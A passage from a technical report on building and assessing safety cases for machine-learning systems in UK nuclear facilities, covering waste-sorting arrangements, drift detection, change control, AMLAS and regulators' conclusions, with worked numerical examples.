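The consequence of missing an item depends on where unflagged waste goes, which ONR does not specify. If the AI flags intermediate-level items and everything else leaves as low-level waste, a missed intermediate-level item is wrongly sent out as low-level waste. If the AI flags low-level items and everything else stays with the intermediate-level waste, a missed low-level item costs money but remains in the more secure store.

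Suppose a batch contains 100 intermediate-level and 900 low-level items. The AI finds 80% of whichever type it looks for and wrongly picks out 5% of the other type. The gamma detector recognises 99% of intermediate-level items and never raises a false alarm. If the AI and the detector make their mistakes independently, four possible arrangements give these results:

| Arrangement | Gamma checks | Intermediate-level items sent as low-level | Low-level items kept as intermediate-level |
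|---|---|---|---|
| AI looks for intermediate-level items, the detector checks its choices, and the rest leaves as low-level waste | 125 | 20.8 | 0 |
| The detector checks every item and decides | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| AI sends its choices to intermediate-level storage, and the detector checks everything else | 875 | 0.2 | 45 |
| AI looks for low-level items, the detector checks its choices, and the rest stays as intermediate-level waste | 725 | 0.05 | 180 |

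The first and last arrangements use equally accurate equipment, but the first misconsigns about 400 times as many intermediate-level items because nothing checks for the AI's dangerous mistake, which is to overlook an intermediate-level item. In the last arrangement, the dangerous mistake is to pick one out, and the detector checks every item the AI picks out.

The safer arrangements take longer. If each gamma check takes 30 seconds, the first arrangement takes about an hour for the batch and the last about six hours, while checking every item takes more than eight. The developers might lose much of the speed they wanted from the AI. They could run several detectors in parallel, or use one to scan whole trays.

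The detector and the camera may also miss the same item. The camera cannot see a small piece of intermediate-level waste under a thick metal plate, and the plate may block much of its radiation. In the third arrangement, if the one item in 100 that the detector misses is always hidden in this way, the number of misconsigned items rises from 0.2 to 1. Spreading the waste out before either check would make such items easier for both to detect.

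A dutyholder could keep the first arrangement and add a final check on the waste that the AI leaves behind. To misconsign no more than 1 target item in 1,000, the final check would have to catch 99.5% of the items the AI misses. To support that figure at 95% confidence, it would have to catch 598 missed items without a failure. Since the AI misses one target in five, the developers would need about 3,000 targets to collect that many misses. Testing the check on items the AI finds easily would provide little evidence of how well it catches the ones the AI overlooks.

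The Engineer's *Nuclear Decommissioning Authority to invest £9.5m in autonomous radioactive waste sorting project* reports that operators currently class all mixed waste as intermediate-level or plutonium-contaminated as a precaution. Contracts Finder (2024) explains that safety measures and limits on time, space and resources can prevent workers from separating waste accurately where it arises. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which is responsible for cleaning up the UK's oldest nuclear sites, is funding a sorting system called Auto-SAS, but ONR does not identify it as the system in the trial.

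ONR cites an estimate by the authority that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million in storage and disposal costs. It could also spare workers a difficult job. Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste* describes operators at Oldbury, a former nuclear power station in Gloucestershire, wearing full protective equipment and sorting debris from fuel elements with long-handled tools that they work over thick walls.

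These benefits can support a BAT argument, but they do not show that a particular arrangement routes waste correctly. ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation, but left that to be shown in the detailed design. Public documents may not show it either, because ONR (2026) withheld some technical and commercial details of the project when it replied to a freedom-of-information request.

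### What waste records can reveal

A safety monitor may miss environmental harm because every action stays within its limits. A robot could grind an object in a glovebox for longer than necessary without hitting the wall or exceeding its permitted force. The extra dust would clog the filters sooner, and the used filters would become radioactive waste. ONR and the Environment Agency suggest a separate monitoring system that checks for more waste, or more radioactivity in the waste, than the dutyholder expected.

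Volume and activity reveal different errors. In the sorting example, suppose the 100 intermediate-level items contain 900 units of radioactivity in total and the 900 low-level items contain 100. If the AI overlooks 20 intermediate-level items and no other check catches them, the number of items leaving as low-level waste rises from 900 to 920, which may go unnoticed, but their total radioactivity rises from 100 units to 280.

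The opposite error mainly affects the volume of stored waste. If the AI wrongly keeps 45 low-level items as intermediate-level waste, the number of items in storage rises by 45%, but their total radioactivity rises by less than 1%. A site that tracked only radioactivity would miss the extra storage.

Apparent improvements also need investigating. When the AI overlooks 20 intermediate-level items, the site stores a fifth less intermediate-level waste, which managers could mistake for a saving. To check, the site can measure the radioactivity of each batch before sorting and compare it with the combined total in the two waste streams afterwards. If the total is unchanged but more of the radioactivity is leaving as low-level waste, the sorter may be missing intermediate-level items.

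Operators already collect much of this information. Their permits require monthly records of disposals, and the Environment Agency normally expects these to include the volume, mass and radioactivity of the waste. But operators have 14 days after the end of each month to complete the records, so a fault that begins on the first of the month could go unnoticed for about six weeks. Checking every container before it leaves would be faster and more sensitive. One missed item with 9 units of radioactivity would add 9% to the 100 units in the low-level batch, but 90% to a container holding 10 of those units.

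The comparison works only if the site measures the radioactivity independently of the AI. If staff calculate it from the category the AI assigned, an intermediate-level item that the AI misclassifies as low-level will be recorded with a low-level item's activity, and the totals will look normal.

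## Keeping the case valid after changes

A test result comes from one version of a model, running on particular equipment with a particular mix of inputs. A change to any of these can make the result out of date, even if the model's parameters stay the same. The dutyholder therefore has to keep supporting the safety case's claim about future performance for as long as it uses the system.

### What can put evidence out of date

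As Adelard warns, retraining can alter a model's behaviour on any input. Other changes leave the model alone and alter its surroundings:

| Change | What may happen | Evidence in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Some errors disappear and new ones appear elsewhere | All tests of the model, and tests of monitors and reviewers that depended on its usual mistakes |
| New software library or processor | Different rounding pushes some scores across a threshold, or answers arrive later | Borderline scores, proofs about the old calculations, response times |
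| Replaced camera | Colour, sharpness and noise differ | Tests that used the old camera's pictures |
| Ageing motors | A robot arm moves more slowly or takes longer to stop | Tests of movements and stopping distances |
| Different lighting | Shadows look like defects or hide them | Tests under the old lighting |
| New mix of inputs | Difficult cases become more common | The overall failure rate |
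| Transfer to another plant | Several of these changes happen at once | Most evidence about behaviour, and the hazard analysis |

A new mix of inputs is the easiest of these to overlook. If the share of outdoor drums in the earlier example rises from 10% to 40%, the corrosion model's overall failure rate rises from 1.4% to 2.6%, even though the model and camera have not changed.

### Moving a model to another plant

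A model can fail at a new location even when its overall accuracy barely drops. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) describes a model that detects faults on power lines, which was trained at one of eight locations in a simulated network and then tested at the others. Average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 67.5%, but false alarms rose from 9% to 34%, while missed faults fell from 40% to 32%. An operator who saw only the accuracy would think the model had transferred well, despite almost four times as many false alarms. The study covered one network and one type of model, so other transfers could go better or worse.

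Robots show a similar pattern. In *FactoryNet* (2026), a model that recognised the stages of a robot's task worked reasonably well when the same robot ran a different program, but only weakly on a different robot. Fault detection was close to guessing for fault types not in the training data.

ONR expects the dutyholder to reassess the safety case when it transfers an AI system to a new use. Lessons from the first use can speed up the second, but they help less if the new use relies more on the AI. A second site could reuse the first site's test procedure and list of hazards, for instance, but would need its own test photographs. Participants in the 2023 trial thought that some tests suppliers normally do at the factory might have to be done on site, because the surroundings can affect the results.

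### Controlling a change

The same participants recommended locking the algorithm and controlling every modification to it. The dutyholder first has to define the version it is locking. The parameter file, program, libraries, processor, alarm threshold and camera settings can all affect the result, so the site should give the whole combination one version number.

The dutyholder also needs the records to rebuild that version. Adelard wants the training data, test data, algorithm, training process and final model all under configuration control, so that nobody can change them without a record. Because the order of the training data can affect the model, the records should include that order and the random values from which training began. Retraining once from the records is a good way to check that they are complete. The retrained model may still differ slightly from the original, so the site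 must keep the original parameter file too. Under ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), sites keep such safety records for 30 years unless ONR approves another period. By then, the site may no longer have a computer that can run the program.

Licence Condition 22 governs modifications to existing plant and processes that may affect safety. Its definition of a modification includes any replacement or repair, so even replacing a camera with an identical one counts. The dutyholder must classify each modification by its safety significance, justify it in writing and, where appropriate, divide it into stages. ONR can require the dutyholder to get its consent before starting a stage.

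ONR's *LC22*, a 2026 guide for inspectors, confirms that Licence Condition 22 covers safety-related software. Inspectors check that a modification's classification reflects what could happen if no safety system intervened. Changing a few lines of code can therefore be a major modification if the AI controls something dangerous. In classifying a change, dutyholders may sometimes take limited credit for proven safety systems that it clearly does not affect.

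The dutyholder then decides how much evidence to replace. Adelard expects any change to the training inputs to require complete revalidation of the model. ONR says not every change requires this, and wants dutyholders to have a proportionate way of judging whether a change affects the inputs, the data quality, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. The two positions are compatible if the dutyholder treats a retrained model as new and uses judgement for changes to the system around a frozen model.

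The tests needed depend on which part of the system changed. A new processor acts on photographs after the camera has taken them, so the site can rerun its stored test photographs, which have known answers, and compare the scores. This may take only a few hours. The site can't use stored photographs to test a new lamp or camera, because the old equipment produced them, so it has to take new ones.

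Before switching to the new version, the site can run both versions on the same live inputs and use only the old one's output. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes such an arrangement, with one live model and one idle. This suits inspection better than control, because if the idle version would have opened a valve further, the site can't observe how the plant would have responded.

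The site should also be able to return to the old version, which means keeping that version's parameters, libraries and any hardware it needs, and practising the switch. Returning helps only if the old version still suits the plant. ONR's inspectors look for controls that prevent conflicting modifications from being made at the same time. If a site retrained its model and replaced its camera in the same week, it would struggle to tell which change had caused a rise in missed defects, or which to reverse.

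### A worked example: replacing a camera

Suppose the corrosion model found all 299 corroded drums in its original test, which supports a miss rate of no more than 1% at 95% confidence. The manufacturer then stops making the site's camera, and the replacement takes sharper pictures with slightly different colours. Some of the evidence survives:

| Evidence | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Static analysis of the program | Yes, if the new pictures have the size and format that the analysis assumed |
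| Records of training and data sources | Yes, but they describe pictures from a different camera |
| Proof that small pixel changes do not alter a score | It is still true, but only for pictures close to the old ones |
| Miss and false-alarm rates | Not without a new comparison or test |
| Threshold of a detector for unfamiliar pictures | No, because every new picture may look unfamiliar |
| Skill tests of reviewers | Yes, if they examine the drum itself; otherwise the site should repeat them |
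| An independent check that does not use the camera | Yes |
| Hazard analysis | Mostly, but somebody must look for new faults, such as an automatic focus that settles on the background |

The site could re-establish the miss rate with another 299 corroded drums, but it would be easier to mount the old and new cameras side by side and photograph every drum with both. When the two verdicts on a drum agree, the new camera has made no difference, so inspectors need to open and examine only the drums on which the verdicts differ.

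Suppose the verdicts differ on 12 of 2,995 drums and inspectors find that all 12 are sound. The new camera changed some false alarms but caused no new misses. At 95% confidence, it causes a new miss on no more than 1 drum in 1,000. If 2% of the site's drums are corroded, the new misses make up at most 5% of the corroded drums. Adding the 1% from the original test gives a miss rate of no more than 6%. The combined confidence is at least 90%, because each of the two results has up to a 5% chance of being misleading.

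That would be enough for a safety case that needed 90% detection at 90% confidence, but not for one that relied on the original 1%. The method also assumes that the drums are a representative sample and that the site knows roughly how many are corroded. If only 1% were corroded, the new camera could be causing misses on up to 10% of the corroded drums.

If the comparison revealed new misses, a conventional program might be able to convert the new pictures to the old colours and sharpness. The site would keep its model and repeat the comparison on other drums. Retraining the model on new pictures might eventually make it more accurate, but the site would then need to test it in full. Buying several spare cameras at the start could postpone the problem for years.

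### Detecting drift

The site can schedule tests around a planned camera replacement, but drift may go unnoticed for months. Its causes include ageing equipment, degraded sensors and new ways of running the plant. Drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring. For example, low winter sunlight through a window could affect photographs every year.

Drift can change the inputs or the relationship between an input and its right answer. Researchers call the second kind concept drift. A delivery of outdoor drums changes the inputs. If the site starts receiving drums that rust from the inside, a photograph that once indicated a sound drum may now be of a corroded one. A monitor that checks only the photographs cannot detect this, because they look normal.

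*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, draws a related distinction between methods that track errors and methods that compare inputs. Tracking errors measures performance directly but requires knowing the right answers. Comparing inputs does not require the answers, but it may raise an alarm over a harmless change.

Some methods try to estimate the error rate without new answers. One reweights old test results to match the current mix of inputs, as in the calculation for outdoor drums. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that the relationship between inputs and right answers has not changed, so they fail under concept drift. Another uses the model's confidence scores, which Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*,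 describe as overly optimistic. Their tool corrects the scores separately for each class, which matters when one class, such as corroded drums, is rare. Disagreement between several models is also a common warning sign, according to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025).

The time to detection varies enormously. Suppose a site photographs 50 drums each working day, 2% of them corroded, and the model normally flags 5% of all drums. The site could use three checks:

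- **Photographing a few reference drums every morning.** If their scores change, the camera or lighting has probably changed. This can reveal a fault within a day, but not a new kind of corrosion.
- **Tracking how many drums the model flags.** If it starts to miss half of the corroded drums, the share it flags falls from 5% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the site needs about 2,700 drums, or 11 weeks. By then the model will have passed about 27 corroded drums. The same fall could also mean that fewer dirty drums were arriving.
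- **Opening ten random drums a week.** This gives true answers, but finds a corroded drum only about once every five weeks. Collecting 29 would take almost three years.

Combining the checks is better than relying on one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a few true answers to correct estimates from many unlabelled inputs. It reports faster and more accurate detection than methods that use either alone.

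A low false-alarm rate can hide a failing anomaly detector. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector trained on 2015 data from an industrial testbed. It was highly sensitive to minor shifts in individual sensors. Recalibrating it with 2017 data kept its false-alarm rate steady on 2019 data, so the system would have appeared healthy to operators. But it could no longer detect anomalies properly. The researchers attributed the failure to concept drift and concluded that retraining was the most reliable remedy. The testbed was not a nuclear plant, so a nuclear dutyholder would need to measure drift on its own data.

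A dutyholder can prepare for some drift when it chooses the training data. Adelard expects a model trained on a wide range of conditions to cope better with change, though it may be less accurate at first. It also warns that keeping the safety case up to date may be feasible only where the dutyholder expects few changes. ONR and the Environment Agency report a possible gap in good practice for maintaining and testing AI systems, so the first sites to use AI may have to work out their own maintenance and testing schedules.

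### Why continuous learning is hard to justify

A model that learned in service could adapt to drift without engineers having to retrain it. But participants in the 2023 trial thought deep, continuously learning systems were "unlikely to be justifiable for use in any safe operation", although they could serve as an aid with no safety role.

The main difficulty is that every learning step creates a new version. If the corrosion model updated itself after every 100 drums, each version would be replaced before it could complete a 299-drum test, and the earlier results would be evidence about versions no longer in use.

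Participants in the trial also thought that such a model might challenge the guidance on two licence conditions and the matching permit conditions. Under Condition 22, the dutyholder would have to justify each change before making it, but the change would depend on photographs to be taken the following week. The condition also covers experiments, including non-routine tests, so it might also apply to a controller that tried unusual settings to learn from the results.

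Condition 24 requires people to follow written instructions when they carry out operations that may affect safety. Suppose an instruction requires operators to inspect any drum that scores 0.25 or more. If learning lowers the scores of corroded drums below 0.25, operators can follow the instruction exactly and still miss them.

### The case for bounded adaptation

A plant can still change after its model is frozen. The testbed detector became less useful because its surroundings changed, and a site that takes a year to approve a retrained model may rely on a poor one in the meantime. *TARD* (2025) describes a fault detector that continually adapts to new operating conditions without labelled data and can transfer what it has learned between similar machines. Participants in the 2023 trial also saw possible benefits in adaptation, such as a robot that produced less waste as it improved.

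The strongest argument for allowing adaptation relies on limits that hold whatever the model learns. Adelard would confine continuous learning to uses in which the system can tolerate any future behaviour. In the earlier heating example, a cap on the heater and a minimum water flow kept the temperature within its limit for every combination of settings. A learning controller could search for efficient settings within those constraints, and the temperature would still stay within its limit. The dutyholder could justify the whole permitted range once under Condition 22 and write the constraints into its operating rules under Condition 23. The justification would still have to cover other hazards, such as rapid switching between settings.

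If the system cannot tolerate every output, the dutyholder could restrict what the model may change. For example, a program might adjust only the correction for each thermometer, by no more than 1°C. For a small network, engineers might be able to prove that the output stays safe for every correction in that range.

A third option is to let an idle copy learn while a frozen version does the work, and to replace the frozen version only if the copy passes a test, called a validation gate. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (2026) applies this idea to models that imitate reactor calculations. But frequent updates give bad versions many chances to pass. If a gate has a 5% chance of accepting an unacceptable model, and the site tests one such model every week, there is a 93% chance that at least one will pass within a year. Reducing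 that yearly chance to 5% for models that fail 1 time in 100 would take 689 successful tests per update instead of 299. With new drums each time, that is almost 36,000 drums a year, so a gate is much more practical for a few updates a year.

Adaptation can also hide the faults a system is supposed to find. A detector that adjusts to whatever data it receives may learn to treat a slowly failing pump as normal. The limit on change should therefore apply to the total difference from the version the dutyholder originally justified, so that many small steps cannot add up to a large one. ONR's inspectors already consider the cumulative effects of other modifications and check that dutyholders have not inappropriately divided a significant change into smaller ones.

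## Judging the finished case

Whenever a dutyholder completes or updates its safety case, someone who did not write it has to decide whether it is convincing. This may be an internal independent reviewer or a regulator's inspector. Most of the documents will probably concern conventional equipment, so the assessor first has to find where an AI error could matter.

### A procedure for the assessor

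An assessor can work through the case in five steps:

1. List every claim that depends on the AI, either directly or through another claim.
2. Remove the AI's contribution and see which claims still stand.
3. Trace each claim to its evidence, and check that the evidence concerns the installed version, the real operating conditions and the figure claimed.
4. Look for anything that could make several safeguards fail together.
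5. Search for ways the claim could be false even if every document is accurate.

The first step can reveal dependencies the dutyholder overlooked. If a dutyholder says its AI has no effect on safety functions, Adelard wants a "tangible argument" for this. It points out that even a non-safety AI system may increase risk if frequent failures or false alarms stress operators or other plant systems.

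The assessor removes the AI's contribution by assuming that it will produce the most harmful output it can. ONR (2024) takes a similar approach in its policy on AI regulation. Where conventional measures control the risk effectively, the dutyholder only has to show that a failure of the AI could not cause harm. ONR expects much more explanation if the AI performs a critical function.

The assessor can then concentrate on the claims that still need the AI. Adelard suggests grading these claims by how serious a failure would be and how easily monitors or people would notice it. A detectable failure is low risk if it has a minor effect on safety functions and medium risk if the effect is significant. If the failure is hard to detect, such as a plausible wrong answer, a minor effect makes it medium risk and a significant effect makes it high risk. The grading leaves out how often the AI fails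 because this may be too hard to determine.

### One claim that stands and one that collapses

Suppose a store holds steel drums of radioactive waste set in cement. An AI-controlled crane lifts each drum and photographs it from above, and a second AI model looks for corrosion in the photographs. The safety case makes two claims:

- A dropped drum will not release a harmful amount of radioactive material.
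- The site will overlook no more than 1 corroded drum in 1,000.

The AI controls how high the hoist lifts each drum of cemented waste and when it lets go, so the assessor assumes that every drum is lifted as high as possible and released. A mechanical stop limits the lift to 1 metre. In tests, engineers dropped blocks of the same cemented waste from 2 metres, without their steel drums, and the blocks stayed in one piece. The assessor checks the drawings of the stop, the test showing that it holds against the hoist's full pull, and the records of the cement mix.

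The assessor then looks for other ways the crane could damage a drum. It might swing one into a wall, but its motors cannot move it faster than 0.5 metres per second. At that speed the drum has as much energy as in a fall of

0.5<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 9.8) ≈ 0.013 metres,

or just over a centimetre. It might drop one drum on the corner of another, but the tests included drops onto a steel edge. It cannot drop the same drum repeatedly, because a mechanical latch disables the gripper after a drop until a person resets it.

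The claim about drops is sound. It would have been weaker if the dutyholder had relied on the steel drum to contain the waste, because a corroded drum might split. The claim would then have depended on the AI that looks for corrosion.

**The overlooked drum.** The dutyholder says that the model misses no more than 1 corroded drum in 20, and that an inspector who looks at every photograph misses no more than 1 in 50. It multiplies the two:

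1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000.

Without the model, the inspector would miss up to 1 in 50 corroded drums, which is 20 times the claimed rate, so the claim depends on the model. In testing, the model found all 59 corroded drums it was shown and the inspector found all 149. These results are enough to support the miss rate assumed for each at 95% confidence. The assessor notices that the model's test used an earlier version than the one installed. The dutyholder repeats the test on the installed version with new photographs, and the model passes.

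But the model and the inspector use the same photographs, which do not show the underside of the drum. The staff who assembled the test also used photographs to identify the corroded drums, so it included none that had rusted only underneath. If 3% of corroded drums are like this, both the model and the inspector will miss them, and the overall miss rate will be

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.001 ≈ 0.031.

That is 31 corroded drums in 1,000 instead of one, so the claim is wrong even though the test results are accurate. Even a model that found all visible rust would miss 30 in 1,000. The dutyholder could add a camera to photograph the underside of each drum as the crane lifts it, but would then have to test the new arrangement on drums that another method, such as measuring the thickness of the steel, had shown to be corroded.

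### What AMLAS adds

The second claim failed because nobody had carried the requirement to find corrosion anywhere on the drum through to the choice of photographs. The University of York's AMLAS method is designed to make such gaps easier to see. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published its first version. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain its six stages using the example of a driverless car that has to recognise stop signs:

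1. **Scope.** The team describes the system, its surroundings and the AI component's role. From the hazard analysis, it takes the safety requirements that the component must meet. The car must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames when it is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate each sign to within 1.2 metres.
2. **Machine learning requirements.** The team turns these into measures that developers can test. In the example, mean average precision, a score that reflects misses, false alarms and errors in position, must be at least 0.90. The model must also achieve this in different levels of rain, fog, glare and daylight, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.
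3. **Data.** The team specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It keeps separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. The example's photographs come from Germany, so the team removes signs that UK roads do not have. It also adds synthetic images because there are too few photographs of heavy rain.
4. **Training.** Developers record why they chose each type of model and training method. They test the candidates on the internal test data and select one.
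5. **Verification.** The team tests the chosen model on data that the developers have not used, with extra examples of difficult conditions. It may also use formal verification. In the example, it finds how much fog the model can tolerate and compares this with the fog the car is likely to meet.
6. **Deployment.** The team checks that the installed equipment matches its assumptions, repeats the tests on the complete system and plans how to monitor it. The car's computer stores the parameters less precisely than the development computer, so the team has to show that the model is still good enough.

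Each stage has an argument template, which the team fills in with its own claims and evidence. If the team finds a problem at one stage, it may have to return to an earlier one.

An assessor should closely check the second stage, where the team turns a safety requirement into a score. A detector that found 92% of stop signs and raised no false alarms would have a mean average precision of about 0.92, as developers usually calculate it. It would pass the 0.90 requirement but fail the original requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames. Paterson and colleagues say the team must show that its chosen score satisfies all the original requirements, so the assessor should ask to see how the team showed this.

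Covering every condition also takes a lot of data. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, damage and obstruction. That gives

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations for each type of sign. Some cannot occur in practice, but the assessor should check which ones the team left out and why.

The verification data in AMLAS deliberately include many hard cases, which help find weaknesses. But a nuclear dutyholder that wanted to claim a failure rate would also need a representative test set.

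Training breaks the path from requirement to design to code, and AMLAS replaces part of that path in a nuclear safety case. The assessor can follow a requirement through the data, the training and the tests, and see the reason for each decision. In the drum store, the data stage should have prompted somebody to ask whether the photographs included every kind of corrosion and whether the labels were right.

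AMLAS assumes that the hazard analysis has already identified the correct safety requirements for the component. Paterson and colleagues therefore want teams to combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system, such as York's SACE method, which Mulvana and colleagues tried on a robotic glovebox. AMLAS cannot replace the mechanical stop on the crane or a comparison with conventional ways of doing the job.

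Teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment advice, wildfire alerts and emergency braking for pedestrians. These studies show that people can use it to build a structured argument, but not how much safer it makes the systems. A team that used it for a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer had to reconsider its hazard analysis when a hazard it had missed emerged during deployment. The system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

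AMLAS is mainly for models trained by supervised learning before use, and it does not focus on generative AI such as large language models. It also lists several unsolved problems, including how to set precise safety measures for a model and how to justify the data from a safety perspective.

### Functional-safety guidance

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a sensor and controller that stop a crane before it hits a wall. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes three ways of using AI: inside a safety function, in equipment whose hazards a conventional safety function protects against, and in designing safety functions. The drum store uses AI in the first two ways. The corrosion model is part of the function that finds damaged drums, and a conventional stop protects against the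 AI-controlled crane.

According to Nemko, a testing and certification company, the ISO/IEC report suggests conventional backups, limits on the AI's outputs, and voting between models. It also aligns AI development with IEC 61508.

That document is a technical report, which gives information but does not set requirements. A three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to go further. ISO/IEC registered the first part, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed in April 2026. BSI, the UK's national standards body, says the series will also consider how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

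The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a UK professional body, has published *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*. ONR says this guide draws heavily on IEC 61508 and has ten "pillars" that highlight the risks of using AI in safety systems. It covers the engineering process from hazard analysis to verification and explains how to build an assurance case.

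The three published guides help with different parts of an assessment:

| Guide | Main subject | What an assessor can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Developing one machine learning component | Tracing a safety requirement through the data, training and tests |
| ISO/IEC report | The role of AI in relation to a safety function | Establishing whether a claim relies on the AI or on conventional equipment |
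| IET guide | Functional-safety engineering with AI | Checking for missing steps in the engineering process |

Following any of them does not prove that a particular system is safe enough. In March 2026, Adelard judged AI standards "not mature enough" to be a solid foundation for assessing these systems. It also found that many organisations had published principles for safe or trustworthy AI but said little about how to apply them in engineering. It wants researchers to turn such principles into specific claims and identify the evidence for each.

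### What UK regulators have concluded

The 2023 trial concluded that nobody should assume an AI component can be fully substantiated. In 2024, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC stated that no method existed for quantifying an AI component's probability of failure. They also thought that most AI systems were too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance of safety.

The April 2026 report on the second trial was more encouraging. ONR found no fundamental conflict between existing regulation and the weld and waste proposals, and it reported early signs that suitable system architecture might make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. But it still knew of no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences.

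These findings are consistent. The 2023 conclusion was about proving that the AI component itself is reliable, and the drum store's claim about drops does not require that proof because the mechanical stop and the cement provide the safety. The claim about overlooked corrosion does depend on the AI, and the 2026 report offers much less support for claims of that kind.

The second trial was also a fairly easy test of AI. It covered only static models that each did one task. ONR notes that in some of the applications the AI did not play a significant role in the process, and that other steps would partly compensate for its failures. The conclusion rested on limited information, and ONR did not approve either system.

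Adelard proposes introducing AI in an order that reflects these difficulties:

- AI with minimal effect on safety, such as a tool that predicts when equipment needs maintenance
- safety-related AI that conventional limits and monitors can control
- AI that is hard to monitor but whose failures are tolerable
- safety-critical AI, with strict constraints, where the benefits justify the remaining risk

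Adelard suggests in its plan that regulators might accept the first low-integrity systems within one to five years, and that more critical ones, such as AI in control rooms, might become justifiable in three to ten. It warns that the timing depends on demand and the pace of research, and thinks the industry is still early in the first phase of the work.

### Other regulators and actual use

Approval in one country does not guarantee approval in another. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say they will align their approaches as far as practicable, but each may carry out its own assessment. They also list different starting points for existing requirements, including a Canadian regulatory document on reactor design, US licensing regulations and the UK's safety assessment principles. A supplier selling the same AI system in all three countries could reuse much of its test evidence but might have to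 present it in three different safety cases.

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides for their application to AI. It reported in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient, though some areas might need clarification. Its website now often calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI", including in its description of this review. The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on a framework for using language-processing AI in regulation. The NRC's part covers analysing reports on events at nuclear plants, with experts still making the judgements.

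In the joint paper, Canada's regulator says it prefers simple technology and independent layers of protection to reliance on AI. In 2025 the IAEA, which does not license plants, published what ONR describes as a broad introduction covering data, explainability and the human interface. A more detailed document on safety was due in late 2024, but in April 2026 ONR reported that a document on safety and security was still in preparation.

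Few nuclear plants have used AI in safety roles. In April 2024, ONR was regulating some early uses, but no UK civil nuclear site had used AI to deliver a critical safety or security function. Two years later, ONR reported "only limited examples" of AI in operation at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions. The later statement is compatible with a few such uses, so the 2024 statement may be out of date. The NRC's website, last reviewed in November 2026, describes the agency's preparations, including research, workshops and international projects, but is not a register of approved systems.

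In November 2025, the UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended a programme to increase the use of digital technologies, including AI, in the nuclear sector. The government accepted this and the taskforce's 46 other recommendations in March 2026. ONR plans to review progress on the weld and waste applications with its partners in early 2027.

### Goals or detailed rules

ONR argues that the UK's goal-setting system suits AI better than detailed rules do, because laws, standards and guidance can take years to catch up with a new technology. A detailed rule could also forbid a safe design. In the drum store, for example, a rule requiring every AI component to be 99.9% accurate would rule out the crane, even though the mechanical stop makes the crane's errors harmless.

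But the regulator is assessing its own system, and the second trial did not test the same proposals under a more prescriptive system. The NRC's review is contrary evidence, since it found that the more detailed US framework could also generally accommodate AI.

Detailed rules let suppliers and dutyholders know, before they spend money on a design, what evidence they will need. Under a goal-setting system, dutyholders usually get this certainty from established good practice, but good practice for AI is still developing. ONR expects each application will probably have to define its own framework for evidence in the near term. This can be expensive. ONR also acknowledges that people's assumptions about what a regulator will accept can make them too cautious to propose a better solution.

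For early applications, the flexibility is probably worth this uncertainty, because nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules for every use. Regulators could still require a few basic checks that apply equally well to a corrosion model and a weld model, such as identifying the exact version tested and keeping the final test data away from the developers. The accuracy a model needs depends on what happens when it is wrong, so a single accuracy requirement would not suit both.
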